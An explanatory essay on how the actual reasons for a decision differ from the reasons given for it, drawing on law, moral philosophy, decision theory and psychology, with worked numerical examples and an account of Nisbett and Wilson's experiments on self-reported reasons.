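# Making a Decision and Giving Reasons for It: How the Two Differ and How to Judge the Difference

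## What is the difference between deciding and giving reasons for a decision?

Deciding is settling on one of several courses of action, and giving reasons for a decision is telling someone what supports it. In ordinary conversation, people treat the reasons as a report of how the decision was made. Someone who asks a manager why she hired a candidate expects to hear what led her to do it. But she may leave something out, replace the real reason with a more presentable one, or sincerely believe an account that is wrong. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and economists have all studied this gap between stated and actual reasons, mostly using their own vocabularies. It matters wherever people must rely on someone else's account of a choice, as litigants rely on a judge's and patients on a doctor's.

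The British judge William Murray, first Earl of Mansfield (1705–1793), is often said to have advised a new colonial governor who had no legal training but would have to preside in the colony's courts. The advice was to decide boldly and never give reasons, because the decisions would probably be right and the reasons would almost certainly be wrong.

The story is older than its best-known wording, which begins "Tut, man, decide promptly". The quotation site WIST, in its entry *Murray, William*, traces that wording to John Cordy Jeaffreson's *A Book About Lawyers* of 1867, published 74 years after Mansfield's death, so the wording is poor evidence of what Mansfield said. John Stuart Mill paraphrases the story in *A System of Logic Ratiocinative and Inductive*, first published in 1843. He gives no source and assumes that almost every reader knows the story, so it was evidently widely known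 by the middle of the nineteenth century.

Mill also explained why the advice might be sound. He thought the governor would be drawing on impressions from past experience without first turning them into general principles. Any reason the governor gave would be an afterthought, and Mill thought it would be absurd to suppose that a bad afterthought had produced a good decision. If Mill is right, a poor stated reason is weak evidence of a poor decision. But the advice also leaves the losing party with no reasoning to dispute, a drawback Mill's explanation does not address. Modern courts have only partly abandoned the practice of deciding without giving reasons. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, call reason-giving a hallmark of judicial decision-making and say that one of its aims is to restrain judges' discretion, yet they note that many judicial decisions come without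 detailed reasons, or without any.

### Five terms

We can distinguish how Mansfield's governor reaches a verdict, what influences him, and what he might say to explain it. In ordinary English, "reason" can mean most of these, so fixed terms help to keep them separate.

A *decision procedure* is the steps an agent actually takes to reach a choice, whether they involve explicit calculation, rules, habit or intuition. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that the agent took to favour the choice and acted on. A *causal factor* is anything that would have changed the choice if it had been different, whether or not the agent treated it as a reason. A *justifying reason* is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of the choice, whether or not it moved the agent. A *stated reason* is a consideration that the agent tells others the choice was based on.

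Every choice follows some procedure, even if it is only a habit. Otherwise, the presence of one item on the list guarantees little about the others. When two cousins toss a coin for the last theatre ticket, they have a procedure, and the way the coin lands is a causal factor, but nothing counts in favour of the winner and neither cousin claims that anything does. A shopper takes the jar of jam at eye level and would have taken a different jar if the shop had put that one there. Shelf height is a causal factor in her choice, though she never thought of it as a point in the jam's favour.

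Motivating reasons can also fail to be causal factors. Suppose a couple buy a flat because it is cheap and near a school, and either consideration would have been enough for them. Both considerations motivated them, but neither alone made the difference, since they would still have bought the flat if only one had been true.

A reason can justify a decision even if the agent is unaware of it. Suppose a traveller takes the later of two trains because a friend is on it, not knowing that a fault is about to strand the earlier one. The fault counts in favour of her choice but played no part in it. A reason can also motivate a decision without justifying it, as when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a bacterial infection that the patient does not have. The doctor acted because of the supposed infection, would not have prescribed the drug otherwise, and recorded the infection in the notes, but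 it does not support the prescription. Finally, a stated reason may neither motivate nor justify a decision, as when a guest who dislikes his hosts pleads a headache he does not have.

### Discovery and justification

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave the distinction its standard names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He used "context of discovery" for the way a thinker arrives at a result and "context of justification" for the way the thinker presents and defends it to others. In his view, the theory of knowledge deals with justification, and discovery is a subject for psychology. For example, if a chemist gets the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream, that does not weaken the evidence for the structure.

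Lawyers were already arguing about this difference. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a United States federal judge in Texas, published an article on the role of the "hunch" in judging. He described studying all the material in a case, brooding over it, and waiting for an intuitive flash that connected the question with a decision. He then worked out the reasoning for the written opinion, to justify the intuition to himself and to get it past his critics. This is one judge's testimony about his own mind, and experiments on self-knowledge give some reason to be cautious about such testimony. The admission was still awkward for the legal profession, because its published opinions read like deductions.

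Hutcheson's article suited the American legal realists, who held that legal rules explain much less of what judges do than judicial opinions suggest. Their opponents, the formalists, treated decisions as derived from rules. According to Silveira's *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (2014), Richard Wasserstrom argued in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that the two camps were studying different procedures. The realists studied how judges reach decisions, and the formalists studied how judges justify them. Both could then be right, because a judge might reach a verdict by a hunch and then defend it with a valid argument from the statute.

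Wasserstrom thought that legal theory should concentrate on justification, and several prominent theorists agreed. Neil MacCormick held that what prompts a judge to favour one party is separate from whether good reasons support that party. Joseph Raz took nearly the most extreme version of this position, holding that someone who does what a norm prescribes, even by sheer luck, has done all the norm requires.

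Silveira objects that two categories, discovery and justification, are too few. He argues that writers who disagree about whether the two can be kept apart often mean different things by the words, because each word covers reasons, acts and processes. He divides each context into three, building on Bruce Anderson's 1996 study of how judges and arbitrators describe their own work.

| | Discovery | Justification |
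|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Whatever leads the judge to decide one way, including law, consequences and prejudice | The arguments that support the decision |
| Acts | Insights, the moments at which a possible answer occurs to the judge | Utterances, the words that set out the arguments |
| Processes | Ordering and testing the insights until a decision results | Searching for sufficient arguments and expressing them |

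Hutcheson's case shows one benefit. A flash of insight may be neither deliberate nor rational, but the process of preparing for it and testing it can be both. Hutcheson had his hunch only after studying the whole file, so his procedure would not be arbitrary even if the hunch were irrational.

Under this scheme, the acts of deciding and giving reasons are distinct, since having an idea and stating a defence of it are different events, but the processes overlap. A judge can start looking for public arguments as soon as she has a tentative verdict, and a judge who knows that she must publish reasons cannot finish deciding until she has found acceptable ones. Silveira adds that people justify decisions to themselves as well as to others, and that some are satisfied with a choice only once they believe they could defend it to someone else.

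Reasons are the hardest of the three to sort. In Silveira's example, John's wife invites him to a party. He stays at home because he feels lazy, but he tells her that they are short of money and would have to pay a babysitter, which may be true. Silveira then supposes that John would have gone to the party if he had not had this excuse. In that case the babysitter's fee is a causal factor in his staying at home, but his motivating reason is still laziness.

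Silveira goes further and claims that a good process of discovery adds weight to the justification itself. He takes a case from Anderson about a woman who was opening the trunk of her parked car when a moving car hit the car next to hers, which then hit her. Which of two insurers had to pay depended on whether she was an "occupant" of her car. Either answer fits a tidy syllogism. The arbitrator examined the statute, the contrasting term "pedestrian", legal reference works, an Oxford dictionary, earlier cases and the laws of other Canadian provinces before he concluded that she was not an occupant. Silveira says the same conclusion would have been less well justified without this search.

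MacCormick or Raz could answer that the definitions and precedents justify the conclusion, and would justify it equally well if the arbitrator had stumbled on them. This seems right about the merits of the conclusion. But a reader of the award usually cannot repeat the arbitrator's search, so the fact that he kept looking after finding a convenient definition is evidence that he did not miss a better argument for the other side. The process therefore matters mainly as evidence. This is a weaker claim than Silveira's, but it still gives a reader good reason to ask how the arbitrator reached his decision.

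### Explaining a decision and making it acceptable

Reichenbach and Wasserstrom distinguish how someone reaches a conclusion from how they defend it. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it after it has been made. They focus on decisions that organisations make with the help of algorithms, such as credit scoring. In their usage, an explanation aims to help the recipient understand what actually happened in the process that led to the decision. A justification offers reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the recipient.

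In their example, a bank refuses a loan and explains that the applicant's income is below the threshold for covering the monthly instalments. The applicant can fully understand this and still ask why the threshold is set there. To justify the refusal, the bank has to give reasons for the threshold, for instance that it is meant to keep borrowers out of debts they cannot afford and follows regulatory guidelines.

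An account can succeed at explaining how a decision was made and fail at justifying it, or the reverse. Tajouri and colleagues point out that someone defending an algorithm may appeal to a norm that played no part in its design, provided that the results comply with the norm. This can be a sound defence of the results, but it would be a false account of how the algorithm was designed. Their study of university admissions in France shows the opposite failure. The national platform, Parcoursup, uses a well-known matching algorithm, and its support service can tell applicants how the algorithm works. The designers can also point to the law that authorises it. Rejected applicants with strong school records seldom dispute either point. They believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of his or her choice, and an accurate description of the matching procedure does not answer that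 complaint.

A reason that the recipient accepts is not necessarily a justifying reason as defined above, because people sometimes accept bad reasons and reject good ones. The same paper gives the example of a company that automatically rejects job applicants who live outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the community, but the policy may instead serve to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Many listeners would find the company's explanation reasonable, but their approval would not make it the company's actual reason for the policy or show that the policy is good.

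### A hiring decision in numbers

Most real cases are less blatant than the company's. A reason can be wholly true and still mislead, as a small calculation shows. A manager scores two candidates out of ten on experience, a written test and the impression they make at interview. She weights experience at 0.4, the test at 0.2 and the impression at 0.4, and appoints the one with the higher weighted total.

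| | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B | A's weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.4 | 8 | 7 | +0.4 |
| Test | 0.2 | 5 | 9 | −0.8 |
| Interview impression | 0.4 | 8 | 5 | +1.2 |
| Weighted total | | 7.4 | 6.6 | +0.8 |

A gets the job. The manager writes to B and gives one reason, that A has more experience. This is true, and she did weigh experience in A's favour. A's experience is therefore a motivating reason as well as a stated one, and presumably a justifying one too, if more experienced people do the job better.

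The *counterfactual test* checks whether the choice would have changed if one factor had been different and the rest the same. If we leave experience out of the calculation, A still wins, 4.2 to 3.8. If we leave out the interview impression instead, B wins, 4.6 to 4.2. A therefore won because of the interview impression, which the manager's letter does not mention. The letter also doesn't mention the candidates' test, on which B did far better.

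The test's result depends on which change one imagines. If A's experience score had been below 6 rather than 8, A would have lost, so A's experience is a causal factor. But the manager cited A's *greater* experience, and A did not need that lead to win. If A had scored 7 for experience, the same as B, A would still have won by 7.0 to 6.6. If A had instead scored 5 on the interview, the same as B, B would have won by 6.6 to 6.2.

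The difference matters to B in practice. Suppose B treats the letter as a full explanation, spends a year or two gaining enough experience to match A's score of 8, and applies again against the same rival under the same weights. B still loses, 7.4 to 7.0. Experience alone would have to rise above 9 to change the result, whereas an interview score above 7 would have been enough. The letter gives a *partial rationale*, a stated account that is true but omits something that helped settle the choice.

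### Omission, substitution and invention

The manager's letter is a case of omission. Everything in it is true, and the consideration she names did count with her.

Suppose instead that the manager tells B the post required a certificate that B lacks, when she never considered certificates. This is knowing substitution, and the reason she offers is a *pretext*. It is a pretext even if B does lack the certificate, because she falsely claims to have decided on that ground. John's remark about the babysitter works in the same way. Omission can quickly turn into substitution, as when B telephones to ask whether experience decided the matter and the manager, with the score sheet in front of her, says yes.

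In a third version she keeps no scores. She warms to A in the first few minutes, appoints A, and afterwards says, sincerely but wrongly, that experience decided it. Psychologists use *confabulation* to mean giving a false or unfounded account of one's reasons without intending to deceive. *Rationalization* means building a justification after the choice and presenting it as the reason for the choice. A person can do this knowingly or in good faith, so it overlaps with the last two versions.

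Legal scholars disagree about how much of this a duty of honesty covers. *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, contrasts a narrow idea of candour, which it finds in the work of the legal scholar David Shapiro, with a broader one. The narrow idea forbids a judge to say anything she believes to be false or misleading. The broader one also requires her to disclose weak points in her legal reasoning and psychological influences that may have affected it. The manager's pretext would breach a duty of narrow candour. Her original letter is a harder case, because she may well have known that B would think experience had decided the matter. Broad candour would clearly require her to mention the interview. Neither idea helps much if the manager confabulates, because she then believes what she writes and cannot disclose an influence she has not noticed.

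The three also call for different evidence. The score sheet would show both the omission and the pretext, and a manager who knows what is on it could be pressed into admitting either one. The confabulating manager has no score sheet, and she will sincerely repeat the same wrong answer however hard B presses her. To find out what moved her, someone would have to examine her choices rather than her account, and see whom she appoints when she likes the more experienced candidate less.

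## Can the best way to decide differ from what makes a decision right?

Suppose the hiring manager had sent both candidates her score sheet. Candidate B would know how she reached her choice, but could still ask whether she had picked the better person. To answer that, B needs a *criterion of rightness*, a standard that determines which choice is correct, whether or not anyone consults it when choosing. In hiring, the standard might be how well the new employee does the job. A manager can't observe that in advance, so she has to decide by other means, such as tests and interviews.

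### Criterion and procedure

Philosophers developed this distinction largely in arguments over act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would do more good. A common objection is that nobody could follow the theory in practice. A bystander who stops to compare the consequences of saving a drowning man with those of leaving him is in effect leaving him. Calculating is also an act an agent can choose, so a utilitarian who had to calculate before every act would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end, and could never start.

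Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections conflate two things a moral theory might provide. One is an account of right-making characteristics, the features that make right acts right. The other is a decision-making procedure, a method for picking out the right act with the information people have at the time. Act utilitarianism could correctly explain what makes acts right even if comparing consequences is a hopeless way to find the right act.

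Bales (1973) makes the same case in a Polish journal article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, by comparing moral theory with physics. Someone trapped in a burning building who stopped to work out his body's mass before deciding whether to jump would die in the fire, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are no help in dealing with the world. Bales admits that he has no method for identifying the best act in every case, and he advises looking at what has worked in similar situations. The criterion is still useful because it specifies what a good method should achieve.

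The distinction also protects act utilitarianism from objections to how its followers would reason, but not from objections to which acts it counts as right. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked households to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F to save fuel. The Frenchman expects nearly everyone to comply, so he reasons that heating his own room to 70°F will make him comfortable and do the war effort no harm. Brandt pointed out that if everyone reasoned like this, the country would lose the war. Bales answers that this counts only against the Frenchman's way of reasoning. If every household turned up the heating, the premise that extra heating does no harm would be false. But Bales concedes that if the act-utilitarian criterion makes it right for the Frenchman to heat his room while everyone else complies, Brandt has found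 a serious flaw in it.

### A rule that errs one time in ten

The best procedure by a given criterion can sometimes lead to choices that violate it. For example, an agent faces 100 similar decisions, each between a right option and a wrong one, and the criterion is to lose as little as possible. A wrong choice means a loss of 10. Following a simple rule leads to the right option 90 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 per decision. Calculating always finds the right option, but the effort and delay amount to a loss of 2 each time. By this criterion, the agent should follow the rule, even though it will lead to 10 wrong choices on average.

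| Procedure | Wrong choices | Cost of errors | Cost of calculating | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always calculate | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

In each of the ten cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, calculating would have left the agent 8 better off, since she would have lost 2 instead of 10. By the criterion, she chose the wrong option. But by the same criterion, she should still use the rule, even in those ten cases, because she can't tell in advance which ones they are and would lose 2 every time she calculated to find out.

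Following the rule is better than calculating whenever the rule's error rate multiplied by the loss from an error is less than the loss from calculating. If the rule erred more than 20 per cent of the time, or if a mistake lost her more than 20, she should calculate. She could do better than either procedure if she had a sign of when the rule was unreliable. Suppose she notices an odd feature in 15 of the 100 cases, including all ten in which the rule errs. If she calculates only in those 15, she makes no mistakes and loses just 30.

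### Two levels of moral thinking

The British philosopher R. M. Hare built a moral theory along these lines, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, which their upbringing has made second nature. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to select those principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would need only critical thinking. The archangel would have no use for the rule in the example above, because it could calculate without effort. He also imagined a "prole" who could not think critically at all. Real people fall somewhere between the two.

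Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, treats Hare and the American philosopher Peter Railton as the two models for what he calls indirect utilitarianism. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, distinguishes two forms of consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by how much good they do. *Subjective* consequentialism is the view that people should deliberate by working out which act would do the most good and then trying to perform it. *Objective* consequentialism is only the claim that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. A "sophisticated consequentialist", in Railton's terms, accepts the objective view and is willing to use whatever way of deciding serves it best.

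Saving time is only one reason to avoid calculation. Railton mentions a timid employee who knows that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve. He also describes two husbands who are asked about their devotion to their wives. John says that people should help those they are well placed to help, and that he knows his wife's needs best. Juan says, "I love Linda. I even like her." He gives a more general reason only when a friend presses him about needier people: the world is better when people can have close relationships, and few would have them if everyone kept asking who was neediest.

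Juan's first answer fully states his motivating reasons. He acts for Linda's sake, not for the good of the world. But Railton adds that Juan would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible. The moral standard therefore causally influences how he lives, but it doesn't motivate him from day to day, so he would misdescribe himself if he gave it as his reason for visiting Linda.

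Railton accepts that a person like Juan will sometimes knowingly do wrong. Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she is feeling low, and he pays for an extra trip to see her, although he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton says the trip is wrong, but that Juan may be right to have the character that leads him to make it, because a Juan who could stay at home and write the cheque might be colder and more cynical, and do less good over his lifetime.

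Bernard Williams thought it a grave problem for consequentialism that it might have to remove itself from so much of people's thinking. Railton replies with an imaginary demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to reason like followers of Kant. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and even to erase their own theory from human memory, but this would not make the theory false. He compares this to the difference between the conditions under which a theory is true and those under which people should accept it. (Some philosophers hold that a moral theory must be one that people could teach openly, which would rule out this reply.)

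The reply is logically sound, but people who had forgotten the criterion could not judge their habits by their results, as Juan can. They could not notice if the demon went away and their Kantian habits began to do harm, and they could not use good results to defend those habits.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that Railton is mistaken about where the problem lies. They argue that kinds of relationship differ partly in the conditions that govern them, and that a consequentialist's friendships remain subject to a consequentialist condition whatever his motives are. Linda might be happy with Juan's reasons for visiting her but less happy with the conditions under which he would stop. Railton answers that nearly all commitments are conditional on something, and that an objector has to show that this particular condition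 would destroy the relationship. Whoever is right, Linda would not learn what the condition is from Juan's truthful statement that he loves her.

### Which reason to give for following a rule

In the numerical example, the agent's motivating reason for each choice was that the rule favoured that option. If someone asked why she chose as she did, "because it was the best option" would be a poor answer. It would be false in the ten cases where the rule gave the wrong result and, although true in the other 90, would wrongly suggest that she had compared the options.

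In *Two Concepts of Rules*, John Rawls (1955) distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying a particular act under it. He imagines a son asking his father why a certain man went to jail, and the father replies that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks instead why people put each other in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. Neither reply would correctly answer the other question. A judge who sentences a robber should cite the crime and the law, while a legislator deciding whether to have such a law should look at its likely effects.

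The division also affects what utilitarians have to defend. E. F. Carritt objected that utilitarianism would allow officials to hang an innocent man if this would deter a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do this, and under what rules. He invents an institution, "telishment", whose officials may frame innocent people when they judge it best for society. Nobody could check these officials reliably, and citizens would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. Rawls concludes that utilitarian arguments are very unlikely to justify such an institution, even if a single secret hanging might seem to do good.

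The agent could borrow this structure and say that she chose the option because of the rule, and that she uses the rule because checking every case would take more effort than it saves. But Rawls meant his argument to apply to rules that define an activity. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with baseball, where a batter can't sensibly ask whether he might have a fourth strike this time. He can only ask what the rules are, or whether the game should have different ones. *The Varieties of Normativity* points out that Rawls called this a logical point about what kind of justification is available to someone acting within a practice. The agent's rule, however, merely summarises what usually works, so she can sensibly ask whether it works today.

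J. J. C. Smart's charge of rule worship applies here. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) considers a rule that gives the best results 99 per cent of the time. He agrees that people should follow it when they are short of time or likely to be biased. But he thinks it monstrous for someone to obey the rule if they have worked out the consequences, trust the calculation completely and know that breaking the rule would be better. He compares such a person to a sailor whose almanac gives the ship's position correctly 99 per cent of the time, and who steers by it even when it disagrees with a full astronomical calculation he has made and is sure of.

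Smart is right about the agent's rule. It is justified only because it saves her the effort of calculating, so it is a good reason for her decision only as long as she doesn't know that it gives the wrong answer. If she has already calculated and found that it does, she has already spent that effort, and following the rule would lose her another 10 for nothing.

Whether the agent should trust her own calculations over the rule depends on how often each is right. Smart gives the example of an unhappily married man considering divorce, who will probably exaggerate his misery and underestimate the harm to his children. Suppose the agent's calculations are right only 80 per cent of the time, the rule is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If there are only two options, one method must be right whenever they disagree. The rule alone is right in 18 per cent of all cases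 (0.9 × 0.2) and the calculation alone in 8 per cent (0.1 × 0.8), so she should follow the rule when they disagree. If her calculations were right 99 per cent of the time, the figures would be 0.9 per cent and 9.9 per cent, and she should trust the calculation.

Smart also separates the value of an act from the value of praising it. He imagines a man who dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and rescues a stranger who turns out to be Hitler. Smart says the rescue was wrong because of its consequences, but that a utilitarian should still praise the rescuer to encourage a disposition that usually does good. Such a utilitarian's praise is therefore not evidence that he thinks the act was right. The same would be true of any reasons he gives in public, if he chooses them for their effects.

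### Utility as a summary of choices

In moral philosophy, a utilitarian who says that an act had the highest utility is making a claim about how much good it did. In modern decision theory, the same words often mean much less. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard result, a *representation theorem*, which shows that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected number. Economists call these numbers utilities.

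Suppose Dana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. We can set the utility of tea at 1 and water at 0. If she is indifferent between getting coffee for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of water, coffee has a utility of 0.7. She then chooses coffee over a similar lottery with only a 60 per cent chance of tea. Coffee had the higher utility, 0.7 against 0.6, but the 0.7 only records which lotteries she would exchange for coffee. Citing it therefore repeats that she preferred the coffee and gives no reason why. Another person could have the same preferences because of a medical condition, and he would be assigned the same utilities under the theorem.

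Economists who read utility this way don't claim that anyone computes it. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage compared people choosing between risks to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. The formulas may predict his shots well, but he would not mention them if asked why he aimed where he did.

The hiring manager's weighted totals were different because they were part of her decision procedure. "A scored higher" would have been a true report of how she decided, though B would still want to know what the scores measured.

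### Putting reasons back

In *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List tried to give reasons a formal role. They complained, as Cailloux and Meinard report in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2019), that decision theorists try to account for decisions using only beliefs and preferences, while philosophers have long used reasons and arguments.

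In Dietrich and List's theory, each option has properties, only some of which motivate the agent at any given time. She compares the options by their motivating properties, using a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. Suppose a tenant is choosing between a cheap flat and a quiet one, both near the station. At first only price and distance motivate her, so she prefers the cheap flat. After a month of bad sleep, quiet begins to matter to her too. Her ranking places "quiet and near" above "cheap and near", so she now prefers the quiet flat. An ordinary utility function would show that her preference changed. In the reason-based theory, it changed because a new property came to motivate her, while her ranking stayed the same.

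The theory rests on two conditions. If two options have the same motivating properties, the agent must be indifferent between them. And if a new property begins to motivate her, it must not change her preference between two options that both lack it. Dietrich and List proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when a single ranking of combinations of properties could produce all of those preferences.

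On this theory, the tenant's explanation "because it is quiet" gives information that her order of preference doesn't, though the explanation may be false. A single choice is consistent with many sets of motivating properties, so an observer has to watch how her choices change with her circumstances or rely on her own account.

Cailloux and Meinard are more concerned with advice. They say that analysts who work only with beliefs and preferences find it hard to explain their recommendations, which then seem imposed on clients rather than endorsed by them. They propose basing advice on the client's "deliberated judgment", roughly what the client would think well grounded after considering all the relevant arguments. Their key concept is the decisive argument, which no other argument would ever defeat in the client's eyes. For example, a client may rank one option above another because it is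 better on every listed criterion, then change her mind when someone points out that the list omits fairness, which shows that her first argument was not decisive. An analyst never knows every possible argument, so any claim that an argument is decisive goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

Intuitions about particular cases are a doubtful kind of reason. Suppose a stranger asks for ten dollars and offers a tiny chance of an astronomically large benefit to humanity. If the benefit is large enough, its value multiplied by its probability exceeds the value of the ten dollars, which favours paying. Most people feel sure that they should refuse. Some theorists treat this intuition as evidence and adjust the theory to fit it, for instance by putting an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be.

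One can object that "I should refuse" only claims that the reasons for refusing are stronger, so it can't also be one of those reasons. An upper limit on value would support refusing, but only if the theorist has grounds for believing in the limit other than the wish to refuse. Otherwise the theorist has written an opinion to suit a hunch, as Hutcheson described.

Defenders of intuitive verdicts can appeal to reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Nelson Goodman and Rawls, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. On the usual reading, each gives the other some support. A more modest defence is that a strong verdict is evidence of reasons one hasn't yet put into words. This is plausible for an experienced nurse who feels uneasy about a patient, because she has often learned how such cases turned out. Nobody has had that kind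 of feedback on bargains with strangers over astronomical stakes, so an intuitive verdict about them is a good reason to keep looking for an argument but a weak substitute for one.

### When it pays to intend something

In the cases so far, a good procedure sometimes leads to a bad choice because the agent can't easily tell when it will, or because, given her character, she can't do otherwise. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka found cases in which the agent benefits only from having the intention, and acting on it only makes her worse off.

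In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will reach her bank account in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep it. The terms rule out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to punish her if she doesn't drink.

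Most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But she knows that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will affect only her health. She will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka concluded that if she is rational and foresees this, she can't form the intention to drink. In his view, people form intentions based on reasons for the act itself, and a reward for intending to drink is not a reason to drink.

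He had already found a similar problem in deterrence. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) considers a defender who can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, though retaliating would do great harm and no good. It may then be right to form the intention but wrong to carry it out. Suppose that without a threat there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack in which the defender would lose 100, so her expected loss is 50. A sincere threat reduces the chance to 5 per cent, but retaliating would add 20 to her loss. Her expected loss with the threat is 0.05 × 120 = 6, so the threat is clearly worth making. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating raises her loss from 100 to 120.

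The philosopher David Gauthier at first replied that if it is rational to form such an intention, it is rational to act on it. In the example, the policy of threatening and retaliating has an expected loss of 6 instead of 50, so the defender should retaliate even after the threat has failed. He later gave up this view and proposed, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so will still leave her better off than she could have expected to be if she had never adopted it. Once the threat has failed, the defender would lose 120 by retaliating, whereas her expected loss without the threat was 50, so she should not retaliate. In the toxin puzzle, the person who drinks ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is much better than nothing, so she should drink. Gauthier accepted that conclusion. In his view, people who deliberate as Kavka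 describes never get the million, and a way of deliberating is bad if it leaves people worse off by their own standards.

Michael Bratman objected that an agent can control only what she does from now on. By the afternoon the billionaire has already paid or not paid, so the agent has nothing to gain by drinking, however her life compares with one in which she never formed the plan. Derek Parfit had similarly argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, as when a man facing a robber takes a drug that makes him immune to threats. What he then does under its influence is still irrational. Railton says much the same about Juan, whose trip is wrong even though he has the right character.

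A defender of Gauthier can answer that breaking the plan has a downside, because the scanner would have detected someone who was going to break it. That is a good argument for being the sort of person who drinks, but such a person still gains nothing by drinking once the money has arrived. She is also in a weaker position than the agent who follows a 90 per cent rule, because that agent doesn't know when the rule makes her lose 10, while the drinker knows exactly what the toxin will do. If asked why she is drinking, she can explain how she came to intend it, but she can't name anything that drinking will achieve.

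## Do people know why they chose what they chose?

Juan knows that he visits Linda because he loves her, and the agent with a 90 per cent rule knows that she is following it. The confabulating manager is sincere but wrong about why she appointed A. To find out how common such mistakes are, psychologists often change something that might affect people's choices, check whether it does, and then ask those people for their reasons.

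### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the most famous experiment of this kind, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

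People do not always favour the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites several experiments in which they favoured the middle, for instance when picking a chair or a highlighter pen. But in the stocking study, position clearly affected the shoppers' choices, and they did not report it.

Nisbett and Wilson found something similar with memorised words. They had 81 students learn word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs doubled the average share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

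Some of these explanations may have been right. Of every 100 students who had learned a pair, about 20 gave the expected answer, but about 10 of those would have given it anyway. For those ten, the mother's detergent could be the whole explanation, but no student could tell whether he was one of them. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have affected.

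People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one rating.

### Plausible causes and outside observers

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their view, someone asked for a reason considers what would plausibly cause a choice like that and reports the answer as if he had remembered it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. He will often be right, because plausible causes are often the real ones, but a stranger could have guessed as well.

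Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. They asked women to read a long file on someone applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee at her interview or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five factors had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered only general questions, such as how much more they would like someone physically attractive.

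The table shows how closely the women's reports matched the actual effects and the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Women's reports and actual effects | Women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
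| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women reported accurately what had affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but the observers did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other ratings the women's reports were almost useless, yet they resembled the guesses of people who had read nothing. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

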